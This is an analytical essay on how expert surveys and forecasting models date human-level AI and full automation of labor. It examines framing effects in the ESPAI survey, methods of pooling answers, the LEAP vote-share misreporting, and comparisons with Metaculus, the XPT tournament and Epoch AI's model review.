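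In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period on the list. Estimating when the chance would reach 50% requires an assumption about how it grows after that, which the 10% answer doesn't show. If FAOL is equally likely to arrive in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 330 years. If the ratio between the time to 50% and the time to 10% is instead the same as for people asked for years, whose median answers were 70 and 40 years, the chance reaches 50% after about 88 years.

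Respondents put FAOL far away, but hardly any of those asked to give a number of years called it impossible. Their average answer for when FAOL would reach a 90% chance is about a million years. Four answers of "never" among nearly 400 people would produce that average, with each "never" counted as 100 million years.

Adamczewski also found that opinion about FAOL is polarized. When he fitted a curve to each person's answers and read off the probability for 2080 or 2100, there was one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The answers about HLMI did not split this way. We would expect two clusters if some respondents treated FAOL as roughly the same thing as HLMI and others as a much more distant event. The pattern could also come partly from pooling the two question formats, since fixed-years answers put FAOL later.

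### An assumption that only one question includes

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who fear a major war or a collapse of research funding should therefore give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, and doing so would not be inconsistent.

But the disruption would have to be very likely to explain the whole gap. According to Adamczewski, the combined FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast is a little over 50%. If the events are otherwise identical and a disruption would permanently prevent them, the chance of a disruption by 2051 would have to be about 60%. The raw answers are even harder to reconcile, because reducing a 30% chance within 20 years to 2% would require a 93% chance that science breaks down in that time.

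Even a more ordinary 10% chance of a permanent disruption would matter, because FAOL would then reach 50% only when the HLMI curve reaches about 56%. A straight line between the 50% and 80% points on that curve puts this 12 years after 2047, but the true figure is somewhat lower because the curve is steeper at first. The missing assumption could therefore explain up to about a sixth of the gap.

### How a list of hard cases changes a judgment

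People who were asked about FAOL had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The preprint mentions that thinking through specific examples may have shifted their overall expectations. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, predicts the direction of such a shift.

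According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description *A* has a certain support, *s(A)*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than its alternative *B* is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The central claim is that spelling out what a description includes tends to increase its support. Death "from natural causes" seems less probable than death "from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", although they are the same event. The longer description reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook and makes others more vivid.

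FAOL fails to arrive by a given year if at least one occupation still needs people. Someone who has not thought about particular jobs might see equal support for FAOL arriving and not arriving, with 3 units each, and give it a 50% chance. After she considers surgeons and AI researchers and names a still harder job herself, the support for FAOL not arriving might rise to 9 units, which lowers its chance to 3 out of 12, or 25%. The list also includes truck drivers, who seem easy to replace, but an easy job adds little support for FAOL because one hard job is enough to prevent it.

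So support theory predicts later dates for FAOL, as observed. Strictly, the theory concerns components that exclude each other, whereas surgeons and AI researchers could both remain in work, but the psychological point still seems to apply. However, the theory doesn't predict the size of the effect, and a factor of nearly four is a lot to attribute to five preceding questions.

Any claim about *all* tasks or *all* occupations depends on the hardest case, so a forecaster should look for it. Only people asked about FAOL had to do this, so we can't conclude that the later answers are the biased ones. But the survey used AI research as an example, and its respondents were AI researchers, who may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate.

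### Extrapolating from progress in respondents' own fields

The survey's third method infers a date from past progress instead of asking respondents for one. Respondents said which area of AI they had worked in for longest, how many years they had spent there, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. If a respondent had seen 20% of the distance covered in five years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years.

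The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. (The formula in the article's appendix divides years worked by the fraction covered, which gives the full 25 years in this example. If the 19 years were calculated that way, the remaining wait is shorter than 19 years.) The projection is probably too long for these areas, since 60% of respondents in 2023 had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the field and 17% had seen slower progress.

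This is weak support for the earlier date because the projection concerns the median area, while HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest part of human work. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything. Some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, which may be unnecessary. Others are applications, such as speech recognition, which together probably don't cover all human tasks. If half of the areas reach human level within 19 years, machines could become able to do everything five or 74 years later.

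### How much of the gap is framing

If respondents understood the terms as defined, about 57 of the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in 2023 would be an inconsistency caused by framing. The definitions give no reason for FAOL to come later than HLMI, and the assumption about science justifies perhaps a dozen years of the gap.

Some respondents probably had different events in mind for the two questions. A person who takes "task" to mean a short, well-defined piece of work, and "occupation" to include years of judgment, responsibility and perhaps adoption, can give both dates without contradicting herself. Her answers would not show a framing effect in the strict sense. But the headline date of 2047 would then be a forecast for a narrower event than machines outperforming people at everything.

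The survey data can't precisely separate these possibilities. The HLMI group may have overlooked hard tasks, or the word "occupation" may have made people think of more than the tasks involved, and either would explain the late dates for AI researchers. Both probably contribute, but the first seems to contribute more. Respondents placed some of the greatest difficulty in research and mathematics, where the work is largely solving problems and the job should differ fairly little from its tasks.

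### An experiment that would separate the explanations

AI Impacts could learn a good deal by varying the questions one element at a time and assigning the versions at random.

| Possible cause | Change to the survey | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of disruption | Add the assumption about science to FAOL, and remove it from HLMI | FAOL moves earlier, HLMI later |
| Thinking of hard cases | Ask about FAOL first, and ask about HLMI after a list of hard tasks | FAOL moves earlier, HLMI later |
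| Adoption | Ask separately when machines will actually do most of the work | FAOL moves earlier |
| A narrow reading of "task" | State that tasks include everything a worker does on the job | HLMI moves later |

If a gap of several decades remained after all four changes, it would be reasonable to think that researchers see something in occupations that the argument from tasks leaves out. Dividing the 774 FAOL answers from 2023 among four versions would leave about 190 in each, nearly as many as the entire 2022 round had. That would be enough for a first look because the shifts in question are large, although the answers vary too much for smaller shifts to show up.

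The test proposed for the two formats would also work here. Researchers would ask the same people both questions and show them any conflict between their answers, along with the argument that HLMI implies FAOL. Respondents could then revise either date, or keep both and name an occupation that machines could not do even though they could do every task. Those who kept both would be describing a difference between the events. If most of the others moved HLMI later, the well-known earlier date would be early largely because people hadn't considered some hard tasks. Some would probably change their answers only to look consistent, so it would help to ask respondents for their reasons.

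AI Impacts may already have some of those reasons. After the FAOL question, the 2022 questionnaire had two optional comment boxes, one for how respondents had interpreted the questions and one for the considerations that had mattered to their answers. Comments about regulation, robots or slow-moving employers would show what respondents had added to the definition.

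## How the answers become a single headline year

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date for HLMI from its respondents' answers to other questions, because it did not ask them for a single best guess at the year. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, combined the two question formats, and reported HLMI and FAOL separately. Some of these choices hardly affect the date, while others move it by decades.

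### Fitting a curve to three answers

Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40 has supplied three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues estimate the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve whose shape depends on two numbers. They use software to find the two numbers that minimize the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities.

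Averaging the answers requires a full curve for each person, with a value for every year, because the two formats' answers don't line up. The fixed-years questions also differ in their last period, which is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues say this difference got into an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it for consistency.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fitted curves were extremely poor matches, often passing through two of a person's points but far from the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This reduced the chance of it taking longer than 150 years from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. The fitting rule measures error in percentage points, so this gap of about ten points counts no more than the gap between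 50% and 60%.

Adamczewski tried a rule that penalizes such errors more heavily, several other families of curves, and curves he designed to pass through all three points. None of these changed the combined forecast much. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he writes that he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect.

### Averaging people who disagree

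The method of combining the curves matters more. The table gives two invented respondents' probabilities that HLMI will have arrived. Ana thinks it is close, and Ben thinks it is far away.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 15 | 72% | 6% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% |
| 45 | 100% | 25% |
| 90 | 100% | 50% |

Suppose Ana gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and Ben gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 90. The average of those two times is 50 years. Grace and colleagues average probabilities instead. For each future year, they take the mean of everyone's probability that HLMI will have arrived by then, and the combined forecast is the year when that mean reaches 50%. If Ana gives a 90% chance of arrival within 20 years and Ben gives 10%, the mean is 50%, so the combined forecast is 20 years.

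Another option is to take the median probability in each year. With two people, the median and the mean are the same, so suppose the group has three members who each hold either Ana's view or Ben's.

| Group | Years to 50%, using the mean | Years to 50%, using the median |
|---|---|---|
| One Ana, two Bens | 45 | 90 |
| Two Anas, one Ben | 15 | 10 |

The median follows the majority, however extreme the minority is. When one person changes sides, the median moves by 80 years and the mean by 30. The mean gives the minority some influence, so in the first group one confident optimist cuts the mean waiting time to half of what the other two alone would have given.

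Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. For the near future, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull the mean up. For the distant future, a few low probabilities pull it down. The mean and median curves differ most for FAOL because opinion about it is so polarized.

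Averaging the years is impractical because a few answers of "never" would outweigh all the others. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very low probabilities. If two forecasters answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the first forecaster answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives about 1.0%. But the geometric method doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

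Adamczewski made it usable by capping the extreme answers. He found that the published averages for HLMI and FAOL roughly match a version that raises everything below 10% to 10% and lowers everything above 90% to 90%. This capping is strange because the survey specifically asks for the dates of a 10% and a 90% chance. He prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

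### One date for tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues give the two question formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. Their HLMI date of 2047 therefore falls between the two formats' dates of 2040 and 2057. They don't combine the answers about tasks with those about occupations in this way.

Adamczewski thinks the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should be combined. He argues that readers will remember only one number even if researchers publish two, and will choose the one that suits them. He therefore pooled the answers, resampling those about FAOL, which were fewer, so that both questions had equal weight.

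| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, using the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, using the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, using the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation puts FAOL six years earlier than the published 2116. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, almost the same year that the published HLMI forecast reaches 50%.

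The last row changes both the pooling method and the questions. The new pooling method is why it reaches 80% before either of the other two rows, which a simple average of them could not do. Still, the move from 2047 to 2073 seems to come mostly from adding the occupations. Straight lines between the points in the table suggest that averaging the HLMI and FAOL curves would give a 50% chance by about 2080. The actual curves would probably give a somewhat earlier date, because both flatten over time.

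Giving HLMI and FAOL equal weight is also a choice. If every answer counted once, HLMI would have more than twice the weight of FAOL, and the combined date would presumably be earlier. Adamczewski himself would rather not publish a median year, and suggests saying instead that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103.

To see which date other writers repeat, he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. One of the six was about interest rates, to which FAOL seems at least as relevant as HLMI.

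Seven articles are too few to estimate the size of this preference. If they were a random sample, the true share giving only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. But if writers who gave a single date had been equally likely to choose either one, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would have been about 1 in 64. Writers therefore probably do prefer the earlier date, perhaps just because HLMI is closer to what people usually mean by human-level AI.

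AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended the reanalysis and new open-source code to readers. The old analysis had required someone to run a set of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. The journal version of the survey paper, published in October 2025, still kept the original averages and the separate dates.

### Precision and sample size

Charts of the survey results show a narrow band around the average curve, which is a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. To calculate it, software draws many new samples at random from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and averages each one. The band covers the middle 95% of those averages.

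The 95% interval around the average has to be narrow with this many respondents. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. With 1,714 answers about HLMI, the standard error of the average is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of 1,714, or about 1.2 percentage points. The interval therefore extends at most about 2.4 points either way, however much respondents disagree.

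Expert opinion varies more widely than this band, though a casual reader could confuse the two. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart, so he shows the middle half instead. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048. Respondents may not realize how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

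A slowly rising average curve can mean that everyone is unsure of the date, or that people are confident of very different dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) separated these two sources of variation in LEAP's expert forecasts and found that each accounts for roughly half of the total. Such a breakdown can't detect framing effects if everyone reads the same question.

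Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many respondents. The 2023 survey had a narrower band than the 2022 survey because it had nearly four times as many respondents. Grace and colleagues note that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

Framing effects don't shrink as more people respond. If all 18,459 researchers with working addresses had replied in 2023, sampling error would have nearly vanished, but we would still expect people asked to name years to give much earlier dates than people asked to name probabilities. The average of many guesses can be quite accurate when people err in different directions, but everyone who reads a question reads the same wording, so any error it causes stays in the average. Grace and colleagues accept that such large framing effects suggest even the combined answers are not an accurate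 guide.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute gave experts on its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. In November 2025, the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the 23% was the average forecast of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

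Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. Barnfield and colleagues make the general point in *Public Opinion Quarterly* (2025) that converting vote shares into probabilities with any precision requires knowing the variance of the estimates.

Suppose a panelist thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 10% will choose it otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a 16% chance, she should expect "rapid" to get about 23% of the vote on average. If she trusts the panel less and thinks the shares would be 70% and 20%, the same 23% corresponds to only a 6% chance of rapid progress. The expected vote share equals her own probability of rapid progress if she expects the panel to vote unanimously and correctly.

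The institute accepted the criticism and by early December had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was, but the panel's vote will be on record and can be used to score the forecasts. Its researchers also said that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which is a fair point because the criticism concerned only one of 18 questions.

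The correction can't show which question people thought they were answering. One superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, so others probably misread it too.

Another complaint was that panelists could not choose anything slower than the slow scenario, in which AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The institute replied that the wording "best matching" covers slower outcomes too. It also said that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, so people evidently disagreed about the present as well as about 2030.

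Later surveys asked more directly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked respondents for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. The average expert in LEAP had expected 72% of the panel to choose one of those two, but LEAP surveyed a different group, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording. LEAP has since asked panelists when they expect the rapid scenario, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

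### Whether there is one opinion to report

The LEAP error was fairly easy to correct because the institute knew what it had asked. Deciding what to report is harder when two reasonable questions about the same event get different answers. Adamczewski mentions in a footnote that "purists" might call expert opinion on full automation "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree.

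He pools the answers anyway, because he thinks that a survey has to combine them to be useful and that scientists routinely combine things that are only partly alike. He also notes that the original researchers already pool the two formats, so anyone who objects in principle to combining different framings should object to 2047 as well as to 2073.

This is a good argument for treating the two framing effects consistently, but it doesn't show that the pooled date is anyone's opinion. If one wording makes people answer too early and the other too late, averaging may cancel some of the error. If one wording is sound and the other is misleading, averaging moves the estimate away from the sound answer. And if people form their opinions while reading the question, the pooled date depends on which wordings the researchers happened to include. Adding a third wording with equal weight would change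 the date without anyone having learned more about AI.

The survey's questions about extinction seem to be a counterexample, because the answers changed little with the wording (Grace et al.). In 2023, each respondent saw one of three versions of a question asking for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause or period in the question | Median | Mean | Answers |
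|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

A separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes also had a median of 5%. AI Impacts concludes in its FAQ that the finding of at least a 5% risk is robust across the variants.

That conclusion is reasonable for the 5% threshold, but the answers are less consistent than they look. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome more believable, as support theory predicts. In odds, the difference between 5% and 10% is about as large as the difference between 30% and 50%, the two formats' answers for HLMI within 20 years. It looks smaller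 because both percentages are low.

Rounding could hide further differences. Few people would answer 6% or 7%, so the median tends to land on a round number such as 5% or 10%. If the typical respondent's view moved from 4% to 7%, the median might well stay at 5%, and a slight further increase could then move it to 10%. Rounding affects the means less, and they do vary with the wording. The 5-point gap between the highest and lowest means is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

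A median can stay the same even when the distribution of answers shifts, as it did for the question about extremely bad outcomes. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

AI Impacts also considers whether people who answer 5% mean something far smaller. It thinks this unlikely, since someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers much higher than 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny risk. So rounding can explain why the median hardly moves, but probably not why it is as high as 5%.

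All of these questions asked for a percentage. In the experiment that produced the nearly millionfold difference in extinction estimates, people saw examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts notes that it knows of only one such result and that the lower estimates are not necessarily better. Still, ESPAI used two question formats for its HLMI dates but has not tested whether a change like this would affect its extinction answers.

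Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5% as everyone else. AI Impacts uses this to show that people worried about AI risk did not produce the result. The matching medians also suggest that for many respondents 5% is a natural way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". People can sincerely hold that opinion for a long time without having a precise probability in mind, and many researchers' views on when HLMI will arrive may be similarly vague.

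## The spread inside the survey and the spread between methods

Two wordings of one survey produced median forecasts 69 years apart, a gap that may be ordinary for forecasts of advanced AI. We can judge the size of this within-survey spread by comparing it with the between-method spread, the distance between the median years that different forecasting methods produce. The between-method spread is harder to measure because different methods seldom forecast quite the same thing.

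### Comparing like with like

Two median years are comparable if they refer to the same event, come from forecasts made at about the same time, rest on the same assumptions and mark the same point on the probability curve. Ignoring any of these conditions can make forecasts look closer together or further apart than they are.

A 2022 tournament shows how much the choice of event matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, debating them in teams and revising them. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. To count, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, do well on interview-level programming problems, and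 learn an old Atari game in at most 100 hours of play.

The 2022 ESPAI round also gave 2060, but for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people and is much harder than passing those four tests. After the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor or transform the economy as profoundly. This is closer to HLMI, and the median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance. The superforecasters who answered had also put advanced AI at 2060, so the same people match the survey or contradict it depending on which of their answers we use.

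Comparing forecasts made in different years can mislead in a similar way. Hadshar lists the tournament's forecast of 2060 near the 2016 ESPAI round's 2061, but the superforecasters were looking 38 years ahead and the survey respondents 45. The problem is worse when opinion moves quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast on Metaculus's AGI question was 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 it was 2033. Compared without regard to when they were made, these forecasts would look like a disagreement of nearly four decades on a single platform, perhaps between some of the same people.

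Forecasts also come with conditions that are easy to leave out. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and says that, if it does, the median year is 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. A colleague who gives it an unconditional 50% chance by 2050 thinks AGI by then is more likely than she does, but both forecasts would appear in a table as "2050".

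Finally, forecasts can nearly agree at one point on the probability curve and be far apart at another, so a writer can make them look more or less alike by choosing which point to quote. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts in 2023, five of which came from people's judgment rather than an explicit model. Those five reached a 10% chance in years ranging from 2024 to 2029, a 50% chance from 2039 to 2060, and a 90% chance from 2077 to 2241.

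### Four waiting times from one survey

Comparisons within ESPAI meet most of these requirements. The answers come from the same month, and we can compare them all at 50% probability. The main exceptions are the assumption about science, which only the HLMI question includes, and the chance that respondents read "task" narrowly. The table combines the survey's two variations, using the raw 2023 medians that Adamczewski tabulated.

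| Median wait for a 50% chance | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 40 years |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 70 years | **Extrapolated:** about 88 to 330 years |

The range in the last cell comes from two assumptions about how the chance grows after 50 years, when it is only 10%. A third assumption, that the format doubles the wait for FAOL as it does for HLMI, gives 140 years.

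Even without this cell, the waits range from 20 to 70 years, a difference of 50 years and a factor of 3.5. Including the cell at its lowest extrapolated value, 88 years, increases the difference to 68 years and the factor to 4.4, and including it at 140 years increases them to 120 years and 7.

The published 2023 forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL average over the two formats, so the gap between them understates the effect of wording. They are still the fairer benchmark for other methods, whose dates are mostly averages too. The two forecasts differed by 69 years, or a factor of 3.9. In 2022 they were 38 and 142 years, a difference of 104 years, or a factor of 3.7.

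### What the other methods gave between 2020 and 2023

Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines*, compared several approaches to forecasting transformative AI, which he describes as powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had produced many of the underlying reports. His table gives about a 50% chance by 2060 based on expert surveys, and about 50% by 2055 based on biological anchors, Cotra's model of the computation needed to match a brain. A projection of long-run economic growth implies explosive growth in the world economy, of more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky's own estimate was about 50% by 2060.

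How close these dates are depends on which survey question is used. The survey row comes from the 2016 round, and Karnofsky notes beside it that slightly different questions, shown to fewer respondents, gave much later dates. If the row used the FAOL date from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2138, the gap between the survey and biological anchors would grow from five years to 83.

Epoch AI's review is broader. The table shows its figures, some of which Epoch AI interpolated from forecasts with only a few points.

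| Forecast | Source of the number | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Judgment | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgment | 60% | 2040 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | Judgment | 60% | 2043 |
| ESPAI 2022, tasks only | Judgment | 40% | 2059 |
| Karnofsky | Judgment | 44% | 2060 |
| Biological anchors | Model | 47% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 25% | 2064 |
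| Semi-informative priors | Model | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Model | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights | Model | 8% | After 3000 |

The model-based dates differ greatly, largely because the models use different kinds of information. Biological anchors uses detailed estimates of computing costs and algorithms. The whole brain emulation model estimates when researchers could scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. That is a different event from the arrival of AI, which doesn't require copying a brain.

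The three latest dates come from models that use little beyond broad historical patterns. The insights model assumes that AI needs an unknown number of major discoveries and that researchers will keep making them at the steady rate seen since 1945. The phase transitions model is based on how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to much faster modes of production.

**Semi-informative priors**, a model by Tom Davidson, treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next *m* attempts fail, after *n* failures and no successes, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of 16 more is 65/81, which leaves about a 20% chance of success by 2036. Laplace's rule also implies that the first attempt in 1956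 had a 50% chance of success, which is implausibly high. Davidson starts with a lower chance and counts growth in researchers and computing power as extra attempts. Karnofsky reports Davidson's central estimates as 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Max Roser of Our World in Data, who also compared AI forecasts in this period, claimed that forecasters broadly agree on the big picture despite disagreeing about the date. If the big picture is that human-level AI will more likely than not arrive this century, the claim fits all five judgment-based forecasts in Epoch AI's table, which put the chance by 2100 between 67% and 97%. It doesn't fit the three models based on historical patterns, which put the chance at 15% to 21%, or the answers about FAOL in the same 2022 survey, which don't reach 50% until 2164.

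### Whether the methods were closer together than the wordings

The next table compares the spreads using forecasts from about the same period. Each wait is the median year minus the year of the forecast. The benchmark is the 2022 survey because most of the other forecasts also date from around then.

| What differs | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Spread in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question format for HLMI, ESPAI 2022 | 29 | 46 | 17 | 1.6 |
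| Tasks or occupations, ESPAI 2022 | 38 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
| Five judgment-based forecasts | 17 | 39 | 22 | 2.3 |
| Biological anchors or semi-informative priors | 32 | About 300 | About 270 | About 9 |

On either scale, the five judgment-based forecasts were much closer together than the answers to the two wordings, tasks and occupations, even though a range tends to grow as more items go into it. The forecasts were somewhat further apart than the answers to the two question formats.

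However, the result depends on Epoch AI's choice of HLMI to represent the survey. If it had used FAOL, the longest wait among the judgment-based forecasts would have been 142 years instead of 39, and the ratio would have been 8.4 instead of 2.3. The methods appear to agree more closely than the two wordings do partly because the comparison between methods leaves out FAOL, the wording that produced later dates.

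The spread also depends on which forecasts the table includes. Epoch AI left out forecasts with little published explanation, including Daniel Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo has since become known for predicting early dates, so including his forecast might have extended the range toward earlier dates.

The explicit models lead to the opposite conclusion, because the two that Epoch AI's staff trusted most, biological anchors and semi-informative priors, were further apart than the survey's wordings on both scales. Semi-informative priors gives only a 20% chance by 2100, so its median has to be extrapolated. If its probability keeps rising at the proportional rate implied for 2050 to 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2320.

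Semi-informative priors was arguably never meant as a complete forecast, which is a good reason to exclude it from a comparison of final opinions. It deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, and Epoch AI likens such models to a starting estimate that a forecaster would then revise. Karnofsky treats it that way too, listing it under the burden of proof and not among his probability estimates. But the reason for excluding a model has to come from its design, because dropping models for their late dates would guarantee agreement.

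Epoch AI also averaged each group, weighting the forecasts by how much its staff trusted them. The average of the models reaches 50% in 2089 and the average of the judgments in 2045. Counted from 2023, the first is three times as far away as the second, at 66 years compared with 22. Epoch AI warns that the averages are sensitive to the weights and even more to the method of averaging. It used a different method for each group.

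### A closer match from October 2022

The tournament allows a better comparison, because Metaculus had two similar questions open at the time. According to Hadshar, the tournament's criteria for advanced AI were stricter than Metaculus's criteria for "weak AGI" and less strict than those for "strong AGI". When the tournament's forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. Consistent forecasters on Metaculus should therefore have put the arrival of the tournament's advanced AI between those years.

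The tournament's experts forecast the event for 2046 and its superforecasters for 2060. The superforecasters' date was 20 to 32 years later than the platform's, and their expected wait was at least twice as long. Both forecasts date from the same day, and the tournament's definition of the event falls between those in the platform's two questions, so this is probably the cleanest comparison between methods from the period. The difference is much smaller than the 104-year gap between tasks and occupations, but about as large as the effect of question format.

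The tournament participants also gave inconsistent answers. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the shares were about 36% and 61%, and the two-year difference between the deadlines can hardly explain either gap.

In the same follow-up survey, the median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so before 2100. A later deadline can't make the event less likely. The follow-up had no prizes for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters, so people may have answered hastily. But the institute had just spent months asking them to think about such questions.

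Model forecasts are similarly sensitive to their inputs. When Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' estimates into the biological anchors model and kept Cotra's assumptions about the computation required, the median moved from around 2050 to around 2080. A typical table comparing methods uses one date from each, but at least the survey, the tournament and this model could each have produced a date decades away from the one in the table.

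### The forecasts of 2026

By 2026, the dates had moved much closer to the present. Between April 20 and May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same article describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

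The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. As in the tournament's questions, the event differs from HLMI. It excludes physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, and both differences should make the event easier to achieve.

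The conditional dates are earlier than the panel's overall medians. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line puts 62.5% at around 2057. The institute doesn't report the same detail for superforecasters in its summary, but they also gave an 80% chance, so a similar correction would move them to the mid-2050s. (These are rough figures, since the median answers to different questions needn't come from the same person.)

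As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The question has nearly 2,000 responses and defines AGI by four conditions. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, considers this definition poor.

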